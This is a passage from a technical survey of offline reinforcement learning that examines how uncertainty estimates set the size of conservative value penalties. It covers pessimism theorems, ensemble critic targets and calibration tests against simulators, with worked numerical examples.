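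Over the nine locomotion datasets, the method averaged 91.2, compared with 75.3 for TD3-BC (averages calculated for this report). On the two largest AntMaze datasets it scored 79.7 and 76.1, where TD3-BC scored 0.2 and 0. A narrower test replaced only the policy step of IQL, keeping its value learning and all settings the same. The score rose from 35.2 to 55.4 on one large maze and from 40.7 to 51.6 on the other, but fell slightly on one of the two small mazes, from 64.0 to 63.1. Even this test does not isolate the effect of the exponential, because the new policy step also maximises Q-values directly, which IQL's does not.

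The Morse network's kernel scale $\lambda$ also affects the results. In AntMaze, Srinivasan and Knottenbelt found that a scale of half the number of action dimensions worked best. A scale of 1 seemed to constrain the policy too little, and a scale equal to the number of dimensions constrained it too much. They also found that the network separates recorded actions from random ones and from recorded actions shuffled between states, though this test does not involve the critic's errors.

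Zhou, Luo and Huang (2026), in *Conservative Query and Adaptive Regularization for Offline RL under Uncertainty Estimation*, brought the Morse score into CQL in July 2026. Their method, CQ2L, also takes on the problem of poor recorded actions. Its penalty is

$$\alpha(s,a)\,\big[Q(s,a) - Q(s,\tilde a)\big],$$

where $a$ is the current policy's action and $\tilde a$ is a preferred action. At the start, $\tilde a$ is the recorded action. At intervals during training, an oracle compares the policy's action with the recorded one in selected states, and the better of the two becomes $\tilde a$. The Morse network filters the candidates, so that the oracle only judges actions close to the data.

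Zhou and colleagues first tried a linear weight, $\alpha(s,a) = (1-M)\,\alpha_0$. It proved too weak, because most scores during training were high. An action with a score of 0.95 gets only 5% of the maximum weight $\alpha_0$. They also found that the weights did not differ enough between actions. Their replacement uses the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the scores on the dataset:

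$$\alpha(s,a) = \alpha_0\,(1-M)^{\sigma}\, e^{-M/(\beta\mu)}.$$

The minus sign in the exponent is inferred from the paper's description of the curve, in which the weight approaches zero as $M$ approaches 1 and a larger $\beta$ makes it stronger at low scores (own derivation). With a plus sign, a larger $\beta$ would weaken the penalty, and the weight would peak among fairly familiar actions. For $\mu = 0.8$, $\sigma = 0.1$ and $\beta = 1$, it would reach 2.5 times $\alpha_0$ at a score of 0.92 and then drop back to $\alpha_0$ for a completely unfamiliar action. With the minus sign, the weight rises steadily with unfamiliarity and never exceeds $\alpha_0$. The table compares this weight with the linear rule for the same invented $\mu$ and $\sigma$ (own calculation).

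| Morse score | Linear weight | Curved weight, $\beta = 1$ | Curved weight, $\beta = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In this example, the curve solves the problem of weakness, since its weight at a score of 0.95 is more than four times the linear weight. But it also narrows the relative difference between actions. The linear weight is four times as large at a score of 0.8 as at 0.95, while the curved weight at $\beta = 1$ is only 1.4 times as large. A $\beta$ of about 0.15 would restore the factor of four, but both weights would then be below 0.002.

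Because the score is bounded, errors in it change the weight much less than errors in T-CQL's $u$ do. If an action that should score 0.2 gets 0.95, its weight at $\beta = 1$ falls from 0.76 to 0.23, a factor of 3.4. In T-CQL, estimating $u$ at 0.1 when it should be 3 reduces the weight by a factor of 330. The drawback is that no state's weight can exceed $\alpha_0$, so $\alpha_0$ has to be high enough for the worst case.

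On D4RL, CQ2L averaged 91.4 on the locomotion tasks and 75.8 on AntMaze, compared with 79.1 and 49.0 for CQL. The gain was largest in the two biggest mazes, where the scores rose from 23.5 to 65.4 and from 22.5 to 73.2. But CQ2L, unlike CQL, used 90,000 answers from the oracle, which was the critic of a stronger policy trained partly through interaction with the environment, so the comparison was not purely offline. CPI, the best offline method in the comparison, averaged 89.9 and 69.3 without any queries, and it beat CQ2L on three of the six mazes.

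Zhou and colleagues estimated roughly what the query filter and the adaptive weight each contribute by switching them off in turn on two locomotion and two AntMaze tasks. They credit the adaptive weight with the improvement on locomotion, where the data cover most situations and the filter made little difference. In AntMaze, where coverage is poor, they credit mainly the filter, which keeps the oracle's preferred actions close to the data. The weight was meant to help with sparse data, yet it gets the most credit where the data are already good. The ablations do not compare the exponential weight with the linear one. The case for the exponential factor therefore depends on the observation that the linear weights were too small, which a larger $\alpha_0$ might also have fixed.

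## What the theorems require of an uncertainty estimate

The exponential weights in T-CQL and CQ2L come without a proof that they are the right size. Existing theorems tie the required size of a penalty to the actual error of the value estimates. The central theorem, in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020), limits how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one if the penalty is at least as large as the error everywhere.

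### The bound

Jin and colleagues consider episodes of $H$ steps, with rewards between 0 and 1 and no discount. The records must come from the environment where the policy will later act, but the behaviour policy may have chosen its actions in any way and left most of them untried. The algorithm works backwards from the last step. At each step it estimates the Bellman update from the data, subtracts a penalty $\Gamma(s,a)$ and picks the action with the highest result:

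$$\hat Q(s,a) = (\hat{\mathbb B}\hat V)(s,a) - \Gamma(s,a).$$

Here $\hat V$ is the algorithm's own estimate of the next state's value, and $\hat{\mathbb B}\hat V$ is the Bellman update according to the data. With perfect knowledge of the environment, the update would be $\mathbb B\hat V$. The penalty is valid if, with probability at least $1-\xi$,

$$\big|(\hat{\mathbb B}\hat V)(s,a) - (\mathbb B\hat V)(s,a)\big| \le \Gamma(s,a)$$

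for all states, actions and steps at once. The paper's term for such a penalty is a $\xi$-uncertainty quantifier. Whenever the inequality holds, the learned policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

$$V^{\pi^*}(s_1) - V^{\hat\pi}(s_1) \;\le\; 2\,\mathbb E_{\pi^*}\Big[\sum_h \Gamma_h\Big].$$

The left side is the shortfall compared with the optimal policy $\pi^*$. The right side is twice the sum of the penalties on the states and actions that $\pi^*$ would visit. If the optimal policy takes ten steps with a penalty of 0.05 at each, the shortfall is at most 1, however poorly the data cover everything else.

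### The step that fails when the penalty is too small

The proof starts from the error $\iota(s,a) = (\mathbb B\hat V)(s,a) - \hat Q(s,a)$, which is negative when the algorithm overestimates an action. Jin and colleagues split the shortfall into three sums:

$$-\sum_h \mathbb E_{\hat\pi}[\iota_h] \;+\; \sum_h \mathbb E_{\pi^*}[\iota_h] \;+\; \sum_h \mathbb E_{\pi^*}\big[\hat Q_h(s_h,\pi^*) - \hat Q_h(s_h,\hat\pi)\big].$$

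The first sum follows the learned policy's path and the other two follow the optimal policy's. The three-state example from earlier, now with a discount of 0.9, illustrates the split. Starting in state 2, the unpenalised policy goes on and jumps, which earns 0.9 instead of 6. Jumping has a predicted value of 9 and a true value of 1, so its $\iota$ is $-8$ and the first sum is $0.9 \times 8 = 7.2$. The optimal policy stops at once, where the data are perfect, so the second sum is 0. The third is $6 - 8.1 = -2.1$. The total is 5.1, which equals the shortfall of $6 - 0.9$ (own calculation).

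The third sum can never be positive, because the learned policy picks the action with the highest $\hat Q$. A valid penalty takes care of the other two by guaranteeing that

$$0 \le \iota(s,a) \le 2\Gamma(s,a).$$

The left inequality holds because the overestimate, $-\iota$, equals the error of the estimated update minus $\Gamma$, and $\Gamma$ is at least as large as that error. This removes the first sum. The right inequality turns the second sum into the bound. The factor of 2 covers the case where the estimated update was already too low by $\Gamma$ before the algorithm subtracted another $\Gamma$.

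When $\Gamma$ is too small, the left inequality fails and the first sum can no longer be dropped. That sum is the dangerous one because the learned policy is chosen for its high predicted value, which favors the places where the error is largest. Jin and colleagues call this a spurious correlation between the policy and the errors.

One can also follow the proof with a penalty of the wrong size. Let $B(s,a)$ be a valid penalty, and suppose a method uses $cB$ instead. For $c$ below 1, the same steps give (own derivation)

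$$\text{shortfall} \;\le\; (1+c)\sum_h\mathbb E_{\pi^*}[B_h] \;+\; (1-c)\sum_h\mathbb E_{\hat\pi}[B_h].$$

For $c$ of 1 or more, the second term disappears. Doubling the necessary penalty therefore raises the bound from $2B$ to $3B$ per step, and only along the optimal path. If the penalty is half the necessary size, the second term adds $B/2$ at every step of the learned policy's path, where nothing limits $B$.

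### Ten unseen actions

A numerical example with one state and eleven actions shows this asymmetry (own calculations). One action is worth 1.0 and has enough records that its value is known exactly. The other ten are worth 0 and have no records. The critic's predictions for these ten have independent errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

The largest of the ten predictions averages about 1.54, so without a penalty the policy usually takes an unseen action and earns nothing. The table shows the results when the policy subtracts a penalty from each prediction before choosing an action.

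| Penalty on unseen actions | Average of the highest penalised prediction | How often an unseen action wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.54 | 82% |
| 0.4 (two deviations, estimated at 0.2) | 1.14 | 57% |
| 2 (two calibrated deviations) | −0.46 | 1.3% |
| 2.8 | −1.26 | 0.07% |
| 10 | −8.46 | practically never |

Subtracting two standard deviations selects the known action almost every time if the deviations are calibrated. If the method estimates the deviation at 0.2 instead of 1, the same rule subtracts only 0.4, and the best unseen action still scores higher than the known one on average. The method ranks the actions correctly by uncertainty, with none for the known action and equal amounts for the rest, but its nonzero estimates are five times too small.

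A penalty of 10 does no harm here, because the optimal action is the known one and carries no penalty. But an oversized penalty can make the policy miss a better unseen action. If one of the ten unseen actions were really worth 3, a policy without a penalty would usually take it. With a penalty of 2, the policy would take it about half the time, with 2.8 about a fifth of the time, and with 10 never. The theorem's bound grows from 4 to 5.6 to 20 across these three penalties, but the actual loss never exceeds 2, the difference in value between the good action and the known one.

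This holds for a penalty that the algorithm subtracts from the value. An oversized weight in the CQL loss also has the side effect described in the previous section, where a weight of 403 pushed the recorded action's value above its target.

The example also shows that validity is sufficient but not necessary. The penalty must be 2.8 for all ten errors to stay within it with 95% probability. With a penalty of 2, all ten stay within it only 63% of the time, yet the policy goes wrong in 1.3% of cases, because underestimates are harmless here and an overestimate matters only if it exceeds 3.

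The inequality must hold for all state-action pairs at once, a requirement that summaries can easily obscure. *Diverse Randomized Value Functions* (2024) restates the definition as an inequality that, for all state-action pairs, holds with probability at least $1-\xi$, which can be read as a separate guarantee for each pair. In the example, a separate 95% guarantee requires a penalty of only 1.96, but all ten errors then stay within that penalty only 60% of the time. The gap widens with the number of actions, and a policy that maximises over actions will favour those whose values are overestimated by more than the penalty.

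### One overestimate is enough

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, derived the asymmetry for decisions in general, a few months before the theorem above. Suppose someone wants the option $x$ with the highest true value $f(x)$, but can see only an estimate $\hat f(x)$. If $x^*$ is the best option and $\hat x$ the one with the highest estimate, then

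$$f(x^*) - f(\hat x) \;\le\; \inf_x\Big([f(x^*) - f(x)] + [f(x) - \hat f(x)]\Big) \;+\; \sup_x\big(\hat f(x) - f(x)\big).$$

The first term is small if at least one good option has an estimate that is not much too low, but the last term is small only if no option has an estimate that is much too high. In offline learning the options are policies, and there are far more policies than records, so some bad policy will almost always look good.

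Their example has 1,000 actions. The first gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.99, and the dataset contains 10,000 trials of it. Each of the others gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.01 and has a single trial. The first action's average reward will almost certainly be a little below 1, while at least one of the others will almost certainly have an average of exactly 1. An algorithm that picks the action with the highest average will therefore almost certainly choose one with only a 0.01 chance of reward, and more trials of the first action would not help.

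Buckman and colleagues also explain why the penalty has to vary. Subtracting the same large constant from every policy's estimated value makes each estimate a lower bound, but it doesn't change how the policies rank, so the same policy is chosen. This is the clearest theoretical argument for penalties that depend on the state. It does not count against CQL, whose penalty already varies even though it has a single weight.

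They also analyse partial pessimism, where a setting between 0 and 1 scales the penalty. Their bound has the same $1+c$ and $1-c$ factors as the derivation above, but its second term depends on the least certain policy instead of the learned one. They note that the best setting generally lies between the extremes. This fits the example, where a penalty of 2 found the action worth 3 more often than the fully valid penalty of 2.8 did.

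### How the penalty depends on counts

In a tabular problem, meaning one with a short list of states and actions, a standard inequality for averages supplies a valid penalty. Buckman and colleagues apply Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of $n$ bounded outcomes can stray from its expected value, to every state-action pair at once. With confidence $1-\delta$, the error is at most

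$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\min\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n(s,a)}}\sqrt{\tfrac12\ln\frac{2|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|}{\delta}},\; 1\right),$$

where $|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|$ is the number of pairs and $1/(1-\gamma)$ the highest possible value. With 1,000 pairs and 95% confidence, the penalty is $2.3/\sqrt n$ of that highest value, and it reaches the cap at five records or fewer (own calculation). In the 1,000-action example this gives the good action a lower bound of 0.97 and every other action a lower bound of 0, so the policy chooses correctly.

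No algorithm can improve much on the $1/\sqrt n$ shape in the worst case. For problems that are linear in known features, Jin and colleagues use the feature-based score from the first section, $\beta\sqrt{\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi}$, and prove it valid for a suitable $\beta$. This score behaves like $1/\sqrt n$ in the tabular case. Jin and colleagues also construct problems in which every algorithm has an expected shortfall of at least a constant times the sum of $\sqrt{\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi}$ along the optimal path.

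The theorem's $\beta$, which sets the scale of the penalty, grows in proportion to the number of features times the horizon. With one feature for each of 1,000 state-action pairs and a horizon of ten steps, that product is 10,000. Pushing the penalty below 0.1 would then take around ten billion records of each pair, even ignoring the remaining constants (own calculation). In practice, the theorem can guide the shape of a penalty, but practitioners still have to choose its size.

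CQL's guarantee leads to a similar shape for its weight. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the estimated value of a policy satisfies

$$\hat V^\pi(s) \le V^\pi(s) - \alpha\big[(I-\gamma P^\pi)^{-1} D\big](s) + \Big[(I-\gamma P^\pi)^{-1}\tfrac{C R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt n}\Big](s),$$

$$D(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\Big(\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\hat\pi_\beta(a|s)} - 1\Big).$$

The matrix $(I-\gamma P^\pi)^{-1}$ adds up a quantity over the states the policy goes on to visit. The last term is the sampling error, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward and $C$ is a constant that depends on the randomness of the environment. $D(s)$ measures how far the policy departs from the recorded data. The estimate is a lower bound if $\alpha D(s)$ is at least as large as the sampling error in every state, so a single $\alpha$ must be large enough for the state that needs the largest value.

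With a separate weight in each state, the derivation goes through unchanged, and each state needs only (own derivation)

$$\alpha(s) \;\ge\; \frac{C R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)\,D(s)\,\sqrt{n(s)}}.$$

The required weight falls as the number of visits grows, as in the first section, but it also depends on how far the policy departs from the recorded actions, which $D(s)$ measures. If a state has two equally common recorded actions and the policy always takes one of them, $D(s)$ is 1. If the policy always takes an action that makes up a tenth of the records, $D(s)$ is 9, and a ninth of the weight needed in the first case is enough because the penalty is larger. If the policy chooses actions in the same proportions as the records, $D(s)$ is 0, so the penalty vanishes and no weight guarantees a lower bound.

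The theorem also assumes that every action has some records in every recorded state, so it does not cover untried actions, which are the ones people want a penalty for. Its condition on the weight counts visits to the state, whereas the corresponding condition in the paper's appendix counts records of the state-action pair. For an action with 4 records in a state with 10,000 visits, the appendix condition requires a weight 50 times larger (own calculation).

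Kumar and colleagues prove that CQL's final policy does at least as well as the behaviour policy, to within a margin that shrinks as the data grow. Jin and colleagues instead bound how far the learned policy falls short of the optimal one.

Buckman and colleagues criticise methods that penalise distance from the behaviour policy, among which they include CQL. They show that such a penalty amounts to assuming the highest possible uncertainty everywhere. If its weight is fixed, the penalty remains however much data there is, so the method may never reach the optimal policy. Kumar and colleagues point out that the weight their bound requires falls as data accumulate. Buckman and colleagues reply that a principled schedule for lowering the weight needs an uncertainty estimate anyway, so one might as well use that estimate directly. On an 8-by-8 grid world, where counts are available, the count-based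 penalty did best, and the distance penalty did not reach the optimum even with a large dataset.

### Why the exponential does not follow

None of these results contains an exponential weight. If $u$ is a calibrated standard error, proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, the penalty in the theorems is proportional to $u$. The table compares linear and exponential weights for $u = 1/\sqrt n$, each relative to its value for a state with 10,000 visits (own calculation).

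| Visits | Weight proportional to $u$ | $e^{2u}$ | $e^{8u}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 50 | 2.7 | 50 |
| 1 | 100 | 7.2 | 2,752 |

At $\beta = 2$, the exponential gives nearly the same weight to states with 100 visits and states with 10,000. Raising $\beta$ to 8 makes it match the proportional weight at 4 visits, but leaves it too flat for common states and far too steep for the rarest.

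An exponential weight would have the shape that the theorems support if $u$ were the logarithm of the standard error, because $e^{u}$ would then be the standard error itself (own derivation). Some networks predict a log-variance, but T-CQL uses a variance across time steps and the Morse methods use a score between 0 and 1. For these methods, the exponential is a design choice that needs experimental evidence.

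### What changes with neural networks

A count measures how much is known about a state only if the records of that state alone determine its estimated value. In a neural network, a training step on one state also changes the predictions for others. Buckman and colleagues conclude that counts lose their meaning with neural networks and that the inequalities behind the $1/\sqrt n$ penalty no longer apply. The network may accurately estimate the value of a state with no records because it resembles familiar states. It may also poorly estimate the value of a state with many records because fitting neighbouring states made that estimate worse.

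In 2020 they knew of only one valid uncertainty function for neural networks, the trivial one that returns the highest possible value everywhere. They thought existing estimation techniques captured something like uncertainty but weren't principled enough for the theorem, and they described ensembles as poorly motivated in theory. Their neural network experiments therefore used the distance penalty, even though their analysis favours uncertainty-weighted penalties.

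Later work has tried to close the gap. *Diverse Randomized Value Functions* proves that the lower-confidence-bound penalty from an ensemble of Bayesian neural networks, which learn a distribution over their weights, is a valid uncertainty quantifier in its analysis. If so, Jin and colleagues' bound applies to the penalty. Trained networks may still disagree by less than their errors, and this may depend on whether the ensemble's members share a training target.

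Kumar and colleagues extend CQL's bound to linear features and to neural networks. With linear features, $\alpha$ must also offset any overestimation caused by the features' inability to represent the true values. More data would not remove this overestimation, so a weight based on counts would not account for it. The neural-network bound relies on a simplified theory of training in which each round is a single gradient step. *Incorporating Explicit Uncertainty Estimates into Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning* adds that CQL's implicit uncertainty changes whenever the policy does, and that with networks the CQL loss may behave differently from an explicitly subtracted penalty.

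Theory also gives a reason not to penalize each state and action separately. *Bellman-consistent Pessimism For Offline Reinforcement Learning* considers the set of value functions consistent with the Bellman equations and applies pessimism only to the value of the initial state. Its guarantee holds under weaker assumptions about the function class, for which pointwise penalties have no guarantee. Even in the linear case, its bound improves on that of a recent pointwise method by a factor of the number of features. This is probably because separate penalties treat every prediction as if it could be at its worst at the same time, when a single value function usually could not be wrong in all those places together.

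### Worst case or average case

All of these guarantees concern the worst case. The optimality result of Jin and colleagues is minimax, meaning that no algorithm has a much better guarantee on the hardest problems in the class. An algorithm can be optimal in this sense and still perform poorly on average, or the reverse. A hospital might want the worst-case guarantee, while someone who will face many ordinary problems might prefer the policy with the best average result.

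Buckman and colleagues argue that the distinction matters less than it seems, because realistic problems resemble the worst case. Bad policies far outnumber good ones, and most policies have little data behind them, so an algorithm that ignores uncertainty will probably overestimate some bad policies and choose one of them. This is a good argument for some pessimism, but it does not establish how much.

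*Conservative Value Priors* (Valdettaro, Li and Faisal, 2026) starts with a prior belief that actions have low values, updates it with the data, and chooses the policy with the highest expected value under the posterior. This makes the method conservative without a worst-case criterion. The method also produces an uncertainty estimate, but does not use it directly to choose actions. The NEUBAY algorithm is also Bayesian.

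A state-action pair is supported if the data determine its value under the policy. A pair can be in the dataset without being supported, for example when a demonstration ends before showing the action's long-term results. The main theorem is that, for any dataset and policy, a prior with a low enough mean and a large enough variance gives every supported pair a higher expected value than every unsupported one. A corollary is that, with enough prior variance, the expected values of supported pairs come as close as desired to the true values. Both results apply only to problems with finitely many states and actions and deterministic transitions. They establish that a suitable prior exists, but the right one can depend on the dataset and the policy.

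In the ten-action example, this approach is simple because it doesn't require estimating a standard deviation. An action with no records keeps its prior mean, so the policy chooses the known action whenever that prior mean is below 1. But if one of the unseen actions were worth 3, the policy would never choose it.

To find such an action, a method has to treat the critic's predictions as evidence. Suppose it treats them as measurements with a standard deviation of 1 and starts from a prior with mean −1 and variance 1. It then takes an unseen action only if the prediction exceeds 3, the same threshold as with the penalty of two calibrated standard deviations. If it wrongly uses a standard deviation of 0.2, the threshold drops to 1.08, and the method chooses an unseen action worth nothing 78% of the time (own calculation). The average-case criterion therefore also requires calibrated uncertainty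 whenever the method gives any weight to predictions beyond the data.

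## Tests of uncertainty estimates against known errors

The theorems require a penalty at least as large as the error, but they don't establish whether a trained network's uncertainty estimate is that large. Researchers can check this when they can calculate the right answer or get it from a simulator. These tests examine the estimate itself, whereas a benchmark score also depends on the rest of the method.

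### How a cautious target can produce a bonus

One detail in the training of critic ensembles can turn the penalty into a bonus. For the next state's value in the Bellman target, each critic can use its own prediction, or all of them can use the same cautious one. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, compared the two targets:

$$\text{independent: } y^k = r + \gamma\, Q^k(s',a'), \qquad \text{shared: } y = r + \gamma\,\big[\bar Q(s',a') - u(s',a')\big].$$

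Here $a'$ is the policy's action in the next state and $u$ is the ensemble disagreement. In both cases the final value is the trained critics' lower confidence bound, with a multiple of 1. The shared target looks safer because it also subtracts the disagreement at every update. Most ensemble methods of the time used a shared target.

A small example shows how it can backfire (own calculation, with $\gamma = 0.9$). In one state, actions differ only in strength, and each critic fits a straight line to the values $y_0$ and $y_1$ of two recorded actions, at strengths 0 and 1. The policy considers an untried action at strength 2, where the line gives $2y_1 - y_0$. The action at strength 1 earns 1 and ends the episode, so $y_1 = 1$. The action at strength 0 earns nothing and leads to an unfamiliar state, where the critics' predictions have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2.

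| | Value at strength 0 | Mean at strength 2 | Disagreement at strength 2 | Final value at strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0 on average | 2 | not used | 2 |
| Shared target | −1.8 for every critic | 3.8 | 0 | 3.8 |
| Independent targets | 0 on average, deviation 1.8 | 2 | 1.8 | 0.2 |

The shared target lowers the value at strength 0, which tilts the line upwards and raises the value at strength 2. All the critics have fitted the same two points, so they give the same value for the untried action, leaving no disagreement to subtract. With independent targets, uncertainty about the unfamiliar state makes the critics disagree at strength 2.

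Ghasemipour and colleagues proved the general version for very wide networks, whose training behaves like that of a linear model. Let $\delta^k$ be the part of critic $k$'s predictions that comes from its random starting weights. Let $C$ be a matrix of how strongly each prediction depends on the value of each recorded action, which is $-1$ for strength 0 in the example. The penalties after $t+1$ rounds of training are

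$$\text{independent: } \sqrt{\mathbb E_k\big[(B\delta^k)^2\big]}, \qquad \text{shared: } B\,\sqrt{\mathbb E_k\big[(\delta^k)^2\big]},$$

where $B = I + \gamma C + \dots + \gamma^t C^t$ carries uncertainty back from later states to earlier ones. With independent targets, the square root comes last, so the penalty cannot be negative. With a shared target, $B$ multiplies the deviations after the square root, and negative entries in $C$ can make the result negative. Independent targets guarantee only that the final value is no higher than the ensemble's own mean, however. If the mean is far too high, the lower confidence bound may be too high as well.

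They also checked how easily this happens by simulating 1,000 small problems with linear critics, 30 state dimensions, 30 action dimensions and random rewards. Each dataset held five episodes of five steps. After they discarded the runs in which training could diverge, 221 runs had a bonus for at least one of the 25 next states, so the share of affected states is smaller than 22%. The flaw therefore doesn't need an elaborate construction, but the simulation doesn't measure how often it occurs in practice, where datasets are far larger.

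### Independent critics on D4RL

Ghasemipour and colleagues built MSG (Model Standard-deviation Gradients) on this result. It trains each critic on its own target, and the policy maximises the critics' lower confidence bound. Switching to a shared target changes two lines of code, so the comparison has unusually few confounding differences.

On D4RL's locomotion tasks, four critics with a shared lower-confidence-bound target did worse than a single critic. A shared minimum target matched MSG with four critics, but with 64 its performance dropped significantly on 7 of the 12 datasets, while MSG's stayed the same. In the medium and large AntMaze tasks, both shared-target methods failed completely with either 4 or 64 critics. On the two largest mazes, MSG scored 72.6 and 71.4 with 64 critics and 46.8 and 58.2 with four, compared with 39.6 and 47.5 for IQL. These scores use the best settings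 for each task, which would have been harder to identify from offline data alone.

Later work found a similar split between the tasks. *Towards Robust Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Uncertainty and Smoothness* (2023) uses shared targets for the running robots and independent ones for AntMaze, where a good policy has to depart further from the recorded behaviour. In *Behavior Preference Regression for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a lower confidence bound from four independent critics added at least 10 points on every medium and large maze, where the base version had scored between 10.4 and 52.7.

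Chenreddy and Delage point out another problem with shared targets. When every critic fits the same target, the loss is lowest if they all make the same prediction, so they keep disagreeing only if training stops early or an extra term preserves their disagreement. The collapse of T-CQL's uncertainty head is similar, but it comes from a shrinking weight.

Independent critics are slow to train: in the runtime comparison by Ghasemipour and colleagues, 64 of them trained at about a ninth of the speed of one. They also tried three designs from supervised learning that need less compute: a single network with several output heads, a single network fed several copies of the input, and an ensemble whose members share weight matrices that each member rescales slightly. The version with several heads kept 88% of the single critic's speed. All three designs failed on AntMaze for most settings. Work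 on faster substitutes continues, and *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also gives the compute needed for full ensembles as its motivation.

Even a good ensemble could not always replace the conservative penalty. MSG has an optional term with a fixed weight, modelled on CQL's penalty. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that this term can be necessary when the data are narrow, such as expert demonstrations alone. Such data contain no bad actions, so critics trained on them have no basis for predicting that other actions are bad. The term also helped on hopper and walker2d, where a small deviation can make the robot fall. On the more varied AntMaze data, the best weight was often small, and on one of the largest mazes it was zero.

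This suggests using critic disagreement to adjust a conservative penalty in each state, while keeping some penalty even where the critics agree. T-CQL's weight does this because it never drops below $\alpha_0$, whereas a weight proportional to the disagreement falls to zero when the critics agree exactly.

### More critics, and critics with different slopes

The shared minimum has also worked well in SAC-N, from An and colleagues. SAC-N extends Soft Actor-Critic, a standard online method, from two critics to $N$. The target and the policy both use the lowest of the $N$ predictions. On halfcheetah and hopper with medium data, SAC-N overtook CQL as $N$ grew. This seems to conflict with the drop that Ghasemipour and colleagues saw at 64 critics, though differences between the two implementations may explain it.

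An and colleagues also measured the penalty, defined as the mean prediction minus the minimum. With ten critics on halfcheetah's medium data, the penalty was much larger for random actions than for recorded ones throughout training. The gap between the two widened as they added critics. Some of that widening comes simply from taking the minimum over more critics. By their formula for the minimum, going from two critics to ten would widen the gap 2.6-fold even if the critics' disagreement stayed the same (own calculation).

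Random actions are an easy test of uncertainty estimates because most of them are far from anything in the data. A trained policy seldom chooses such actions. It is more likely to choose an action that is close to a recorded one and has a high predicted value, and the critics may agree on that value even when it is wrong.

The cause is the similar slopes mentioned earlier. Suppose all the critics agree about a recorded action $a$, and the policy moves a distance $k$ away from it in direction $w$. Their disagreement at the new action is then approximately

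$$k\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma\, w},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the critics' slopes at $a$. If the slopes all have length 1 and any two have a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, the bound that An and colleagues prove puts this at no more than $0.058k$ in at least one direction, for a task with three action dimensions (own calculation). A policy that moves in that direction meets almost no penalty.

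Their second method, EDAC (Ensemble-Diversified Actor-Critic), adds the training term that pushes the critics' slopes apart. This term increases the critics' disagreement as soon as an action leaves the data, in every direction, so EDAC needs fewer critics. But the term's weight also helps determine how quickly disagreement grows with distance from the data, so the size of the uncertainty estimate depends on a chosen setting as well as the amount of evidence (own inference).

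SAC-N takes the lowest prediction for each action separately, as if every action could be at its worst at once. Chenreddy and Delage describe this problem in terms of uncertainty sets. Suppose one critic values two actions at 4 and 0, and another values them at 0 and 4. A policy that chooses each action half the time is worth 2 according to both critics, but SAC-N values it at 0 (own example). Chenreddy and Delage's alternative accounts for which errors occur together.

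### Penalties compared with a simulator

In the tests so far, disagreement was higher where data were sparse, but nobody compared it with the size of the critics' errors. That comparison is easier for a dynamics model, a network that predicts the next state and reward from the current state and action. A researcher can load the same state and action into the real simulator and measure the prediction error. Model-based methods train a dynamics model on the dataset, then train the policy on short sequences generated by the model, called rollouts. They subtract an uncertainty penalty from the predicted reward to discourage the policy from exploiting the model's mistakes.

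Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, did this for six penalties, all computed from ensembles of models that predict both an average outcome and its noise:

- the largest noise that any member predicts
- the largest difference between two members' average predictions
- the ensemble's standard deviation, which combines disagreement with predicted noise
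- the ensemble's variance, the square of that deviation
- how much the members differ in the probability they give to a sampled next state
- the statistical divergence between one member and the rest

The easier test measured the errors that models trained on one D4RL dataset made on data from other policies. The harder test started with policies trained inside the model without a penalty. It kept the five whose returns the model overestimated most and used the simulator to replay the states those policies reached, in order to measure the errors that a penalty is supposed to catch.

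In the table, each cell gives the penalty's rank correlation with the true error, followed by its linear correlation. A rank correlation of 1 means that the penalty orders the errors perfectly, and a linear correlation of 1 means that penalties and errors lie on a straight line.

| Penalty | Halfcheetah, other policies | Halfcheetah, exploited model | Hopper, other policies | Hopper, exploited model |
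|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted noise | 0.78, 0.55 | 0.58, 0.42 | 0.71, 0.41 | 0.73, 0.48 |
| Largest pairwise difference | 0.79, 0.62 | 0.58, 0.52 | 0.77, 0.57 | 0.75, 0.55 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82, 0.64 | 0.61, 0.52 | 0.79, 0.56 | 0.79, 0.55 |
| Ensemble variance | 0.82, 0.67 | 0.60, 0.49 | 0.79, 0.59 | 0.77, 0.55 |
| Variance of log-likelihoods | 0.13, 0.14 | 0.04, 0.07 | 0.36, 0.12 | 0.50, 0.16 |
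| Divergence from the rest | 0.03, 0.11 | −0.02, 0.06 | 0.11, 0.08 | 0.22, 0.10 |

Four of the six penalties rank errors well on data from other policies. On halfcheetah, but not on hopper, they do noticeably worse in the states reached by policies that exploit the model, which is where a penalty matters most.

The largest predicted noise is the clearest case of an estimate that ranks errors well but gets their scale wrong. On hopper, its rank correlation in the harder test is 0.73, close to those of the other three, but its linear correlation is only 0.48. Lu and colleagues found that its values bunch together at the extreme. This has little effect on a method that uses only the ranking, but a method that subtracts the penalty, or puts it into an exponential, gives nearly the same weight to errors of quite different sizes.

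These correlations don't measure the absolute size of the penalties. Dividing every penalty by five leaves both correlations unchanged, yet in the example with ten unseen actions, a factor of five was enough to make the policy choose badly. A calibration test must compare the values of the penalties with the values of the errors.

### Five predictors that rank well and still undershoot

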